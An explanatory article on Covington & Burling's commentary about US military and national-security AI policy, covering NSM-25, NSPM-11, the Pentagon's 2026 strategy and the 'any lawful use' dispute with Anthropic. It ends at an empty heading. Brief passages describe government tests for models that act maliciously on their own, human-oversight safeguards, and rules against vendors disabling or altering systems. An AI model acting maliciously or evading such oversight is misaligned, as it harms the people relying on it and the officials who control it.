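# Covington &amp; Burling's commentary on AI in US defense and national security policy

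## Who writes Covington's commentary on military AI, and for whom?

Covington & Burling is an American law firm founded in 1919 and based in Washington, D.C. The encyclopedia entry *Covington & Burling* lists ten offices and, for 2024, 1,210 attorneys, who work on lawsuits, corporate deals, regulation and public policy. Its Government Contracts practice advises companies that sell goods or services to the government. Since at least 2018, Covington's lawyers have also published free commentary on how the US government plans to buy, use and restrict artificial intelligence in defense and intelligence.

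The policies Covington's commentary covers have changed often. President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with another memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. The Defense Department, which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It has had a directive on autonomy in weapon systems since 2012. Nearly all of these documents are instructions from one official to others. Covington's lawyers write mainly for companies that sell software to the Pentagon, which have to work out for themselves which parts will end up in their contracts.

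### The publications

Covington publishes its most detailed commentary as client alerts on its website. A client alert is a free legal briefing that a law firm uses to inform its clients and attract new ones. Covington's most important alert for military AI is *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which appeared within weeks of NSM-25 and goes through the memorandum and its companion document section by section.

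Covington publishes shorter and more frequent pieces on a blog, Inside Government Contracts. The blog's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page goes back to a 2018 post on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an early Pentagon AI office, whose work the lawyers described as a priority "to which government contractors should pay attention." Later posts cover the annual defense policy law, a proposed rule for cloud providers and the Energy Department's AI projects. The firm covers legislation separately on another blog, Inside Global Tech, whose *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page carries a quarterly update that had reached the third quarter of 2026.

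The blog's most regular product was a monthly series on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 30, 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. After an opening summary of the order, the lawyers reported each month, from November 2023, on what agencies had done to carry it out. The firm already had a series in the same format on Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order, and that series's July 2024 installment (Covington, 2024) also covered AI developments. Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order*, published that December, also considered how the presidential election might affect the order.

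The series mostly tracked civilian policy. *September 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (Huffman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) covers a proposed Commerce Department reporting rule for large AI models, an audit of how agencies were carrying out the order, and the California governor's veto of a state AI safety bill. It mentions the Defense Department once, as one of at least 31 agencies that had published plans to comply with White House guidance on AI. The series is still relevant to military AI because section 4.8 of the executive order called for the memorandum that became NSM-25. The September post mistakenly gives the reporting threshold for AI models as 10^26 floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, whereas the order's threshold is the total number of operations used to train a model.

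### The authors

Seven lawyers signed the September 2024 post: Robert Huffman, Susan Cassidy, Ashden Fein, Nooree Lee, Ryan Burnette, August Gweon and Catherine Wettach. Huffman, Lee and Burnette also signed a February 2026 post about the Pentagon's new AI strategy, with Stephanie Barna. The career details below come from the firm's biographies, which are also advertisements, though the jobs they list are specific.

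Barna has seen most closely how defense policy is made. As general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee, she handled the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law in which Congress sets defense policy. Before that, she spent years as a senior Army lawyer and performed the duties of an under secretary of defense. She is also a retired Army colonel. Burnette worked in the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which directs the federal contracting system, and helped develop several executive orders on contracting.

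Lee and Huffman advise companies on selling AI to the government. Lee helps them negotiate AI agreements with US agencies and also works on mergers of government contractors. Huffman works on AI, cybersecurity and software supply chains, including who owns the data and software when an agency buys an AI service. He also defends contractors in cases under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies for false claims on government money. Cassidy co-chairs the firm's Aerospace and Defense Industry Group and was once an in-house lawyer at Motorola and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Fein was an Army intelligence officer and then a military prosecutor who led the trial team against Chelsea Manning over the disclosures to WikiLeaks.

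The writers know how a sentence in a Pentagon memo becomes a contract clause, and several of them used to write such sentences. Their expertise is legal, and their careers give them no special authority on whether a given AI system is reliable enough for a given military task.

### How a client alert works

The 2024 alert on NSM-25 is typical of the form. It opens with the date of the memorandum and the earlier order that called for it, then states whom the memorandum covers. The body restates the text under headings, with section numbers so that a company's own lawyers can find the passage. It highlights duties and deadlines: which agency must test what, and within how many days it must share the results. It also compares the new requirements with older White House guidance, so a client doesn't have to read both. Very little of the alert is commentary. The key sentence for a business reader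 predicts that the memorandum would "directly impact companies that support these systems." The alert ends by referring readers with questions to the Government Contracts practice.

The February post in Inside Government Contracts (2026) follows the same structure, with more forecasting. It summarizes two Pentagon memos and a speech by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, then describes what companies should expect. It also covers the disputed subject of usage restrictions. The Pentagon had announced that it wanted no restrictions on the use of AI systems beyond those in law, and that it would put an "any lawful use" term into its contracts. This term lets the government use a system for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own usage policy says. The post reports this and advises that companies will likely need to supply models that "align with the Department's views on model outputs."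 It does not discuss whether a developer should accept the term or whether the government should ask for it.

The commentary shows the same restraint throughout. The 2024 alert reproduces a list of forbidden uses of AI, including removing human oversight from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons, without saying whether the list was too long or too short. Covington does not explain its reticence, but some reasons seem likely. A contractor reading an alert wants to know what to do by which date. The firm's clients also want different things. In its brochure *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Covington counts more than 275 AI clients and describes work for both developers of general-purpose models and companies that use them. Criticizing the "any lawful use" term might please a developer with strict usage rules but annoy a contractor eager to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Covington's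 lawyers also have to negotiate with the agencies they write about.

Lawyers do argue about these policies when a client hires them to. In April 2026 the firm Crowell & Moring filed a brief for four technology trade groups in a lawsuit by the AI developer Anthropic against the Pentagon. The brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), is openly one-sided. The groups called the Pentagon's reasons pretextual and its action contrary to law. But the brief also names the groups and includes a statement on who wrote and paid for it. A client alert is milder in tone and has no such disclosure, so a reader cannot tell whether the firm has a client with a stake in the policy.

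### The firm's commercial interest

Covington earns money when companies decide they need help with government rules. Its alerts and blog posts show prospective clients that its lawyers have already read the rules, and the biographies beneath the blog posts describe the services they offer. The firm therefore has a reason to present each new policy as important and somewhat complicated. It also has a reason to get the details right, because the readers it most wants to impress are companies' own lawyers, who can check them.

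Clients pay Covington to influence policy as well as to explain it. The brochure offers help with "achieving legislative and regulatory goals," and Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms See Lobbying Business Largely Unscathed* (2025) put the firm's lobbying revenue at $2.1 million for the first quarter of 2025, little changed from a year earlier. Two federal lobbying disclosures that list Barna as a lobbyist touch on defense.

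In its filing for the last quarter of 2024, Covington (2025) reported $20,000 from Advanced Technology International, a nonprofit that builds research and development collaborations. Barna and Nicholas Xenakis, a colleague whom the firm lists as a core member of its AI team, contacted the House and Senate about that year's defense authorization bill and about "other transaction authorities," which are powers to make agreements outside the standard purchasing rules. The filing does not mention AI, but the work overlaps narrowly with the commentary. Covington blogged about the authorization act after Biden signed it, and the February 2026 post relays a call from the Pentagon's AI chief for companies to work with the department through the same kind of agreement.

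The other filing, for the second quarter of 2025, has even less to do with the subject. Covington (2026) reported $190,000 from Intellectual Keystone Technology, a patent company with a disclosed link to Samsung Display. The lobbyists contacted the Defense Department and others about intellectual property and supply chains in the display industry.

Neither filing discloses a client on defense AI. The brochure does not name one either, and its list of industries omits defense. The firm may still have such clients, because lobbying filings do not cover ordinary legal advice, which law firms keep confidential. Lee's biography says he advises clients on AI agreements with the government, but the firm does not name them.

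On February 25, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum to suspend the security clearances of Peter Koski and any other Covington personnel who had assisted the former special counsel Jack Smith, and to review the firm's government contracts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Suspension of Security Clearances* (2025). The White House published the memorandum as *Suspension of Security Clearances and Evaluation of Government Contracts*. CNN (2025) reported that the firm would not say whether any of its lawyers held active clearances. As of December 2026, there was no public report that Trump had withdrawn the memorandum or that a court had ruled on it.

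### How a policy reaches a company

Covington comments on several kinds of document, and they differ in whom they bind and in how soon a contractor feels them.

NSM-25, a presidential memorandum, was an order to the executive branch. It applied to the intelligence agencies and, with three exceptions, to any agency using AI as a component of a national security system. That term covers government information systems for intelligence, cryptology, command of forces, weapons, or military and intelligence missions, along with classified systems generally. The memorandum did not itself add terms to contracts. According to Covington, a working group under the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence would send recommendations to the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The council had to consider amending the rulebook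 but did not have to amend it, so contractors reading Covington's alert in November 2024 could not be sure that this process would lead to new duties for them. Agencies could ask suppliers for help sooner, because they had their own testing and oversight duties to meet.

A department directive is standing policy within one department. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the military services and the rest of the Pentagon. It affects companies that make autonomous weapons indirectly, through the design and testing requirements their military customers set.

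A strategy memo from the secretary binds the same organizations but is quicker to produce and usually sets shorter deadlines. The January 2026 strategy gave officials 30 days to complete some tasks. It also addressed contract terms, including "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon had not yet released when Inside Government Contracts described it. The department also planned purchasing criteria that would give it the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

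A statute is the strongest of these, because neither a president nor a secretary can cancel it alone. Some sections of the annual NDAA only assign work to the Pentagon. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires a framework of security standards for certain AI systems, and contractors have to wait for the department to write it. Other sections restrict who may hold a contract. Section 851 of the 2025 act bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire lobbyists who also represent Chinese military companies. Covington first flagged that section in January 2025. Its *New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants Will Take Effect* (2026), published in the month the section was due to start, suggests compliance steps.

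Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly a decision about one supplier can affect other companies once the clauses are in place. A supply-chain security law lets agencies exclude risky technology from their purchases, and standard clauses extend that power to nearly every federal solicitation and contract. In early March 2026, after the two disagreed over Anthropic's terms of service, the Pentagon used this law to declare the company a supply-chain risk. TechNet and the other trade groups explained that, under the clause, such a determination covers anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract. Companies that had built Anthropic's model Claude into their products therefore had to work out whether they must rebuild them, although they had no part in the dispute. That month, a federal court in California blocked a nearly identical determination made under a different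 statute. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals court upheld the determination under the supply-chain law, finding the exclusion justified.

### The policies and their status

| Policy | Kind of document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Department directive | 2012; current version January 25, 2023 | Update ordered |
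| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 30, 2023 | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| NSM-25 | Presidential memorandum | October 24, 2024 | Trump rescinded and replaced it on June 5, 2026 |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2025 | Statute | December 2024 | Law; section 851 had a start date of June 30, 2026 |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | Statute | December 2025 | Law |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Secretary's memo | January 9, 2026 | The AI office that carries it out became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026 |
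| NSPM-11 | Presidential memorandum | June 5, 2026 | In force, in place of NSM-25 |

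## What did Covington say the 2024 memorandum on AI required, and what became of it?

President Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the 2024 presidential election. Covington first covered it in one paragraph of its monthly post for October, reducing it to four points: voluntary safety tests of new AI models, further tests by specialist agencies, a framework of prohibited uses and safeguards, and possible changes to federal purchasing rules. The November client alert covered the same points at much greater length. By then Donald Trump had won, and the lawyers knew that another administration would carry out most of what they described.

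### Whom the memorandum covered

Covington described the memorandum as binding intelligence agencies and other users of national security systems, which is accurate for the rules on how agencies govern their own AI. But the memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also gave tasks to named departments whether or not they ran such systems. For example, the Commerce Department had to arrange tests of commercial models, and the National Science Foundation had to share computing resources with universities. A developer with no defense customers could still be affected, as Covington acknowledged when it predicted "broader impacts outside of the government acquisition context."

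### Testing commercial models

NSM-25 made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers. The institute had to pursue voluntary tests of at least two of the developers' frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge. It would check whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.

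Covington wrote that the institute had to test the two models both before and after their release. NSM-25 required only the tests before release, within 180 days. A different passage gave the institute a general role in testing before and after release, and Covington seems to have merged the two. Because the tests were voluntary, the error would have mattered little to a developer. Covington's omission of the deadline mattered more. The deadline fell on April 22, 2025, three months into the new presidency. Covington also left out the deadlines for the institute's guidance to developers and its recommended benchmarks, which fell on the same day.

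Other agencies would run classified tests. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had the same time to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had to draw up a plan for later testing for chemical and biological threats. Any agency that tested AI systems had to share its results with the institute within 30 days.

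Covington reported that the Energy Department had to finish its first evaluations of an AI model's nuclear risks "within 30 days of the model's availability." Under NSM-25, the 30 days began only when the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, received the model at a suitable classification level. A developer who read only Covington's alert might have expected a government test within a month of every launch.

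Covington's alert also made some of the memorandum's instructions sound stricter than they were. Under the memorandum, agencies that released AI models trained on biological or chemical data had to follow the institute's safety guidance "as appropriate and feasible," and the National Science Foundation had to "seek to convene" researchers and publishers. The alert uses "must" for both instructions, without those qualifiers.

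### The AI Framework

The longest part of the alert covers the memorandum's companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The AI Framework governed agencies' use of AI in national security systems, and was a counterpart to M-24-10, the guidance the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued in March 2024 for AI elsewhere in government.

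It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion
- infer a person's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason
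- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the United States
- circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without warning readers
- remove human oversight from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons

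The list banned less than its title suggests. Two of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Three others allowed the activity under conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties if it tested the system and had trained people oversee it. Covington kept most of those conditions in its version of the list. It also noted that OMB's rules for civilian AI had no outright bans, which was useful for clients selling to both civilian and national security agencies.

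High-impact AI was allowed with safeguards. The category covered AI whose output served as a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Agencies had to check every use against that definition. The AI Framework also presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including:

- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action
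- labeling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat
- working with chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone could accidentally turn into weapons
- deploying malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the AI Framework deferred to Directive 3000.09, which the alert does not mention.

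A separate category protected federal personnel, including service members and people with job offers. It applied when AI was a "significant" basis for a decision, a lower bar than the "principal" basis in the high-impact definition. It was presumed to cover decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, and assessments of health or job performance.

Agencies had 180 days to begin applying twelve safeguards to high-impact AI. The safeguards included assessing risks and benefits, testing the system in realistic conditions, looking for harmful bias, training operators, assigning human responsibility and monitoring the system after deployment. For AI that affected federal personnel, agencies also had to consult the workforce, seek consent where appropriate, tell people when AI had informed a decision against them, and offer a human review where practicable.

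An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the twelve safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Covington's alert never mentions waivers. This is its most serious omission, because a client would conclude that a system that failed one requirement could not be used.

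### An example: biometric identification

Suppose a company supplied software that matches faces in live drone video against a watchlist, and an Army unit used the matches to decide whom to detain. The AI Framework would have presumed this use to be high-impact because the software works in real time and relies only on biometrics, and the unit takes military action based on the result.

If the unit had also used phone-location data to identify people, the presumption would not have applied, because the identification would not have relied on biometrics alone. The Army would still have had to apply the general definition, and the answer would probably have been the same, because a match that leads to someone's detention is plausibly a principal basis for a decision that puts civil liberties at risk.

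Before using the software, the Army would have had to write an assessment showing that the software did the job better than alternatives such as having analysts watch the video. The assessment would also have covered ways the software could fail, such as confusing two faces in poor light. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the Army was not supposed to use the software.

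The Army then had to test the software in realistic conditions, which would mean using drone footage rather than passport photographs. Where practicable, a reviewer not directly involved in developing the software had to evaluate it. The Army also had to check whether accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. It had to teach operators the software's limits, guard against them trusting it too readily, and make clear who was accountable for acting on a match. Once the software was in use, the Army had to list it in an annual inventory of high-impact AI.

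None of these duties fell directly on the company. But the Army might well have lacked access to the company's training data, in which case it had to "obtain sufficient descriptive information from the AI or data provider." The company would then have needed to explain where its images came from, how good they were, and whether they covered the range of faces and conditions expected in the field. The Army would probably also have asked for error rates by demographic group, a list of known failures, and notice of any update that might make its tests outdated.

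Covington's summary mentions the "quality and appropriateness of relevant data" but omits the duty to get information from the supplier, one of the provisions in the AI Framework that most directly affected companies selling AI to the government.

### How the alert's wording compares with the AI Framework

Several of Covington's shorter paraphrases change the meaning of a rule.

| Subject | Covington's alert | AI Framework |
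|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Bans tracking people's exercise of their rights | Bans tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of rights |
| Emotional states | Bans inferring them from personal data | Makes an exception for lawful and justified reasons |
| Biometric identification | Presumes high impact when real-time identification uses biometrics | Presumes it when identification relies solely on biometrics |
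| Uses on OMB's civilian list | Includes those that OMB presumed to affect safety | Includes every activity on the list, in certain circumstances |
| Consent of federal personnel | Agencies must obtain it | Agencies must obtain it "as appropriate" |
| Where the twelve safeguards apply | "only for high-risk AI uses" | High-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel |

Four of the six paraphrases make the rules look stricter than they were. This is probably because the lawyers were condensing a long document, though a law firm also has some interest in giving that impression. The paraphrase in the last row is wrong, and Covington contradicts it a few paragraphs earlier in the alert, correctly saying that the safeguards covered both categories.

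The same row shows that Covington several times mistakenly writes "high-risk" where the AI Framework has "high-impact." The European Union's AI Act also has a "high-risk" category, defined differently, so a company that sells in both markets could easily confuse the two.

### Purchasing rules, and another firm's reading

NSM-25 set deadlines of 30 days for creating the working group on AI purchasing and 210 days for its recommendations. The aims included objective measures of safety, faster purchasing, and simpler procedures for companies without experienced contracting teams. Covington described these aims but again omitted the deadlines.

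Covington also described one provision more narrowly than the memorandum did. NSM-25 required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop ways to warn each other about risky AI systems. Covington describes these as "contractor-developed AI systems," but the memorandum covered any system "developed, deployed, or used by a contractor." Many contractors could therefore have become the subject of a warning, including those that only used another company's model.

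Fuentes, McAdams and Slaughter (2024) of Holland & Knight, another large law firm, had published *White House Memo on U.S. Leadership in AI Signals Opportunities* six days after Biden signed the memorandum. They described a "hot market" for contractors that specialize in AI, advised companies to recruit technical talent, and suggested that construction firms learn to build facilities for large AI systems. They expected significant changes in compliance rules but did not discuss the AI Framework, which prohibited some uses of AI and attached safeguards to others. Covington's alert is drier but much more useful to a company that already has a product to sell.

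### How the forecast held up

In November 2024 Covington wrote that it remained to be seen whether NSM-25 would be "rescinded, replaced, or maintained," which covers every possible outcome. It went slightly further in suggesting that there might be "some continuities" with the first Trump administration, citing a 2019 executive order on AI, two statutes and a 2020 order on agencies' use of AI. This was weak evidence for a forecast about military and intelligence policy, since the 2020 order did not apply to national security systems.

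On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order but left NSM-25 in place. He also ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days. Covington reported the review in its post on January's developments and called the effect on NSM-25 unclear. The Institute for Law & AI had observed during the transition that national security policy tends to change less than other policy when a new president takes over. In April 2025, WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) noted that NSM-25 was still in force and suggested there might be "more continuity than some expect."

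Covington's emphasis had changed by September 2025. In *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) listed NSM-25 among Biden's "safety-focused" measures and described a "significant and rapid shift" under Trump. They did not say whether the memorandum would stay in effect. It lasted until June 5, 2026, a little over 19 months after Biden signed it.

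### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance," which appears to include the AI Framework, with its prohibited uses, high-impact category and twelve safeguards. Trump ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, to issue a replacement governance policy within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. He told them to keep it as consistent as appropriate with OMB's civilian guidance, M-25-21. That guidance has its own high-impact category and minimum safeguards, so the new policy could restore some of what Trump had removed. NSPM-11 itself prohibits agencies only from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although the memorandum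 also called for a classified annex.

Much of the purchasing policy survived. Like Biden, Trump wanted agencies to buy AI faster and from a wider range of companies, to test it, to hire more technical staff and to protect American models from foreign theft. He also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. Covington had cautiously suggested that Biden's policies might continue, which was roughly right on these subjects but wrong about the AI Framework, the topic its alert had covered at the greatest length.

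NSPM-11, issued three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, also added two provisions that affect suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the provision is about capability, a promise not to interfere may not be enough. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually switch it off or update it, so an agency might insist on running the model itself.

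The other provision requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the companies are only subcontractors. NSPM-11 does not define a pattern of conduct, and the policies range from keeping systems controllable to avoiding "ideological bias." Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to the White House.

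As of December 2026, Covington does not appear to have published a post on NSPM-11. Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), published a week after the signing, highlighted the termination provision and predicted that the memorandum's main policies would become contract requirements.

### The arguments over the replacement

The White House argues in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and left the military dependent on single vendors, while rival countries moved ahead with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It also argues that responsibility for AI belongs with commanders and agency heads, who answer to elected leaders. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* quotes Trump as saying that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with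 ideological mandates."

The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit. The biometric example would have required an assessment, field tests, a separate evaluation and an inventory entry, on top of the agency's own approvals. The remark about ideology also has some basis, since the AI Framework directed chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in their agencies' AI governance. The charge about single vendors has little support in the text, because NSM-25 directed agencies to encourage competition and make it easier for new companies to win contracts.

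The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them, whereas the AI Framework had set out concrete steps. It also objects to a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens," because constitutional protections cover many noncitizens. The AI Framework had barred AI from making final immigration decisions, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent.

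EPIC's description of the text is accurate, though it does not mention the governance policy that Trump had ordered within 90 days. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, was more positive. Its *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* found "several restraints and guardrails" in NSPM-11 and in an executive order on AI security from the same week. These included protections against relying too heavily on contractors "with their own agendas." The two groups were partly looking at different things, since most of the specific limits in the AI Framework applied to agencies, while the most specific new limits in NSPM-11 apply to the companies that supply them.

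## How has Covington read the Pentagon's AI office and its 2026 strategy?

NSPM-11's limits on suppliers followed months of conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI model. The conflict centered on a contract term that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 as part of a new AI strategy. Covington explained the strategy in early February, a few weeks before the conflict peaked. The firm had first written in 2018 about the office that carries out the strategy, when that office had a different name and much less power.

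### The office and its powers

On June 27, 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, under the department's chief information officer. In a post in Inside Government Contracts (2018), Covington told contractors to watch the center and reported its one firm power. The rest of the department had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. Otherwise, Shanahan only "highly encouraged" other offices to cooperate.

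The same post mentioned that Google, a Pentagon supplier, had pledged not to pursue further work on Project Maven, an AI program that the new center would take over. Covington's lawyers wrote that, given this experience, a board of outside advisers would help the Pentagon develop principles for the ethical and safe use of AI. Eight years later, the Pentagon responded very differently to Anthropic's objections.

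The center's successor, the CDAO, absorbed it in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the new office was responsible for data and analytics as well as AI, led the department's policy on all three, and reported directly to the deputy secretary. Its control over data was incomplete, because the department's chief data officer worked with the CDAO but still reported through the chief information officer.

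On August 14, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) down a level, under the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg argued that this would put AI strategy, development and deployment under one official and make clear who was responsible for the department's main AI platforms. Supporters said it would create "a powerful innovation engine." Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the military that AI "isn't a priority," whatever the intent.

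The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion" and cites a precedent that supports the critics. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said that this had reduced its influence, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary. But within five months of the CDAO's demotion, Hegseth had given it new powers over data, although it had to rely on the under secretary to enforce them.

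Most recently, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted." But the office became harder to follow from outside. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that its new website listed only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and control.

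### The January 2026 memoranda

The Pentagon issued three memoranda on January 9, 2026. Lee, Barna and colleagues, in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, covered all of them on February 3, together with a speech that Hegseth gave on January 12. Most of the post is about the first memo, the AI strategy, in which Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects":

- **Swarm Forge** pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
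- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds AI-enabled simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into new weapons much faster.
- **Project Grant** uses AI to put changing pressure on adversaries, in place of fixed deterrent postures.
- **GenAI.mil** gives civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models at all classification levels.
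- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build and deploy AI agents for the department's internal business.

Each project has one leader and reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Every military department and command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow these.

Covington describes the projects accurately but sometimes more blandly than the strategy does. It described Agent Network as "battle management and decision support." In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) said the project would extend "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so a developer with a policy on weapons would want to know that the project includes it. Covington also omitted the six-month deadline, July 9, 2026, for showing each project to its first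 users.

The strategy increased the CDAO's authority most over data. The office could now order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, such as developers. Anyone who refused a request had seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary, who could resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. Inside Government Contracts reported these rules but omitted that releases had to be "consistent with security guidelines" and that disputes could go to the deputy secretary.

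Covington was less exact about new models. It wrote that planned purchasing criteria would ensure the Pentagon's "access" to the latest versions within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wanted them "deployed" within 30 days, which is harder because software normally needs a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it can run on a military network. A company could hand over a model on the day of its release and still miss the target while waiting for approval. The strategy made 30-day deployment a "primary procurement criterion," so a slow supplier could lose a competition.

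To speed up such approvals, Hegseth told the under secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Covington mentioned the board in its summary of the speech. Hegseth's list of obstacles included testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules, so the board could set aside many of the department's own safeguards. His reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. Covington did not report Hegseth's reason, which is the strategy's plainest statement of how much risk the Pentagon was prepared to accept.

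The other two memoranda were about organization. One turned Advana, the Pentagon's aging data platform, into a "War Data Platform" that AI agents could use. The second made the under secretary for research and engineering the department's single chief technology officer and replaced three committees with one small group. Covington concluded from all this that speed, readiness to connect with military systems and well-managed data would matter as much to the Pentagon as a company's past performance.

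Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* reached nearly the same conclusion but gave companies more warnings. One concerned an order that Covington left out, which required program managers buying AI to insist on open interfaces. The interfaces had to be documented well enough for another company to connect its own software without the original contractor's help. Holland & Knight advised suppliers to work out which technical data they could share and which trade secrets they needed to protect.

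### "Any lawful use"

A short passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" later became the most important part of the strategy. In it, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" to mean that the Pentagon would not use models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers, and would use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

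The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity, and the under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Covington reported both requirements but left out the deadlines, which Holland & Knight included.

Covington also slightly changed the meaning of the second requirement. It wrote that there should be no usage constraints "beyond those imposed by statute." Hegseth's word was "lawful," which also covers limits set by the Constitution and treaties. For example, the Constitution limits searches, and treaties limit whom soldiers may attack. A company relying on Covington's wording could have thought the Pentagon was claiming more freedom than it was.

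Even so, the term considerably reduces a developer's control over how its model is used. If the developer's usage policy forbids customers to let a model choose targets without human review, but no law requires that review, the Pentagon could use the model that way despite the policy. The developer would also have little say over which uses are lawful, since the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally judge that first.

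Covington's advice to align models with the Pentagon's views on their outputs fits the requirement on objectivity. It might also cover a model that refuses military requests, because a refusal is an output. But it doesn't help a company whose models produce acceptable outputs but whose contract restricts their use. Holland & Knight noted that problem, writing that the Pentagon's demands could create "tension with common commercial safety guardrails" and with acceptable-use policies. The firm suggested that companies might need a separate product for the military.

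### The Anthropic dispute

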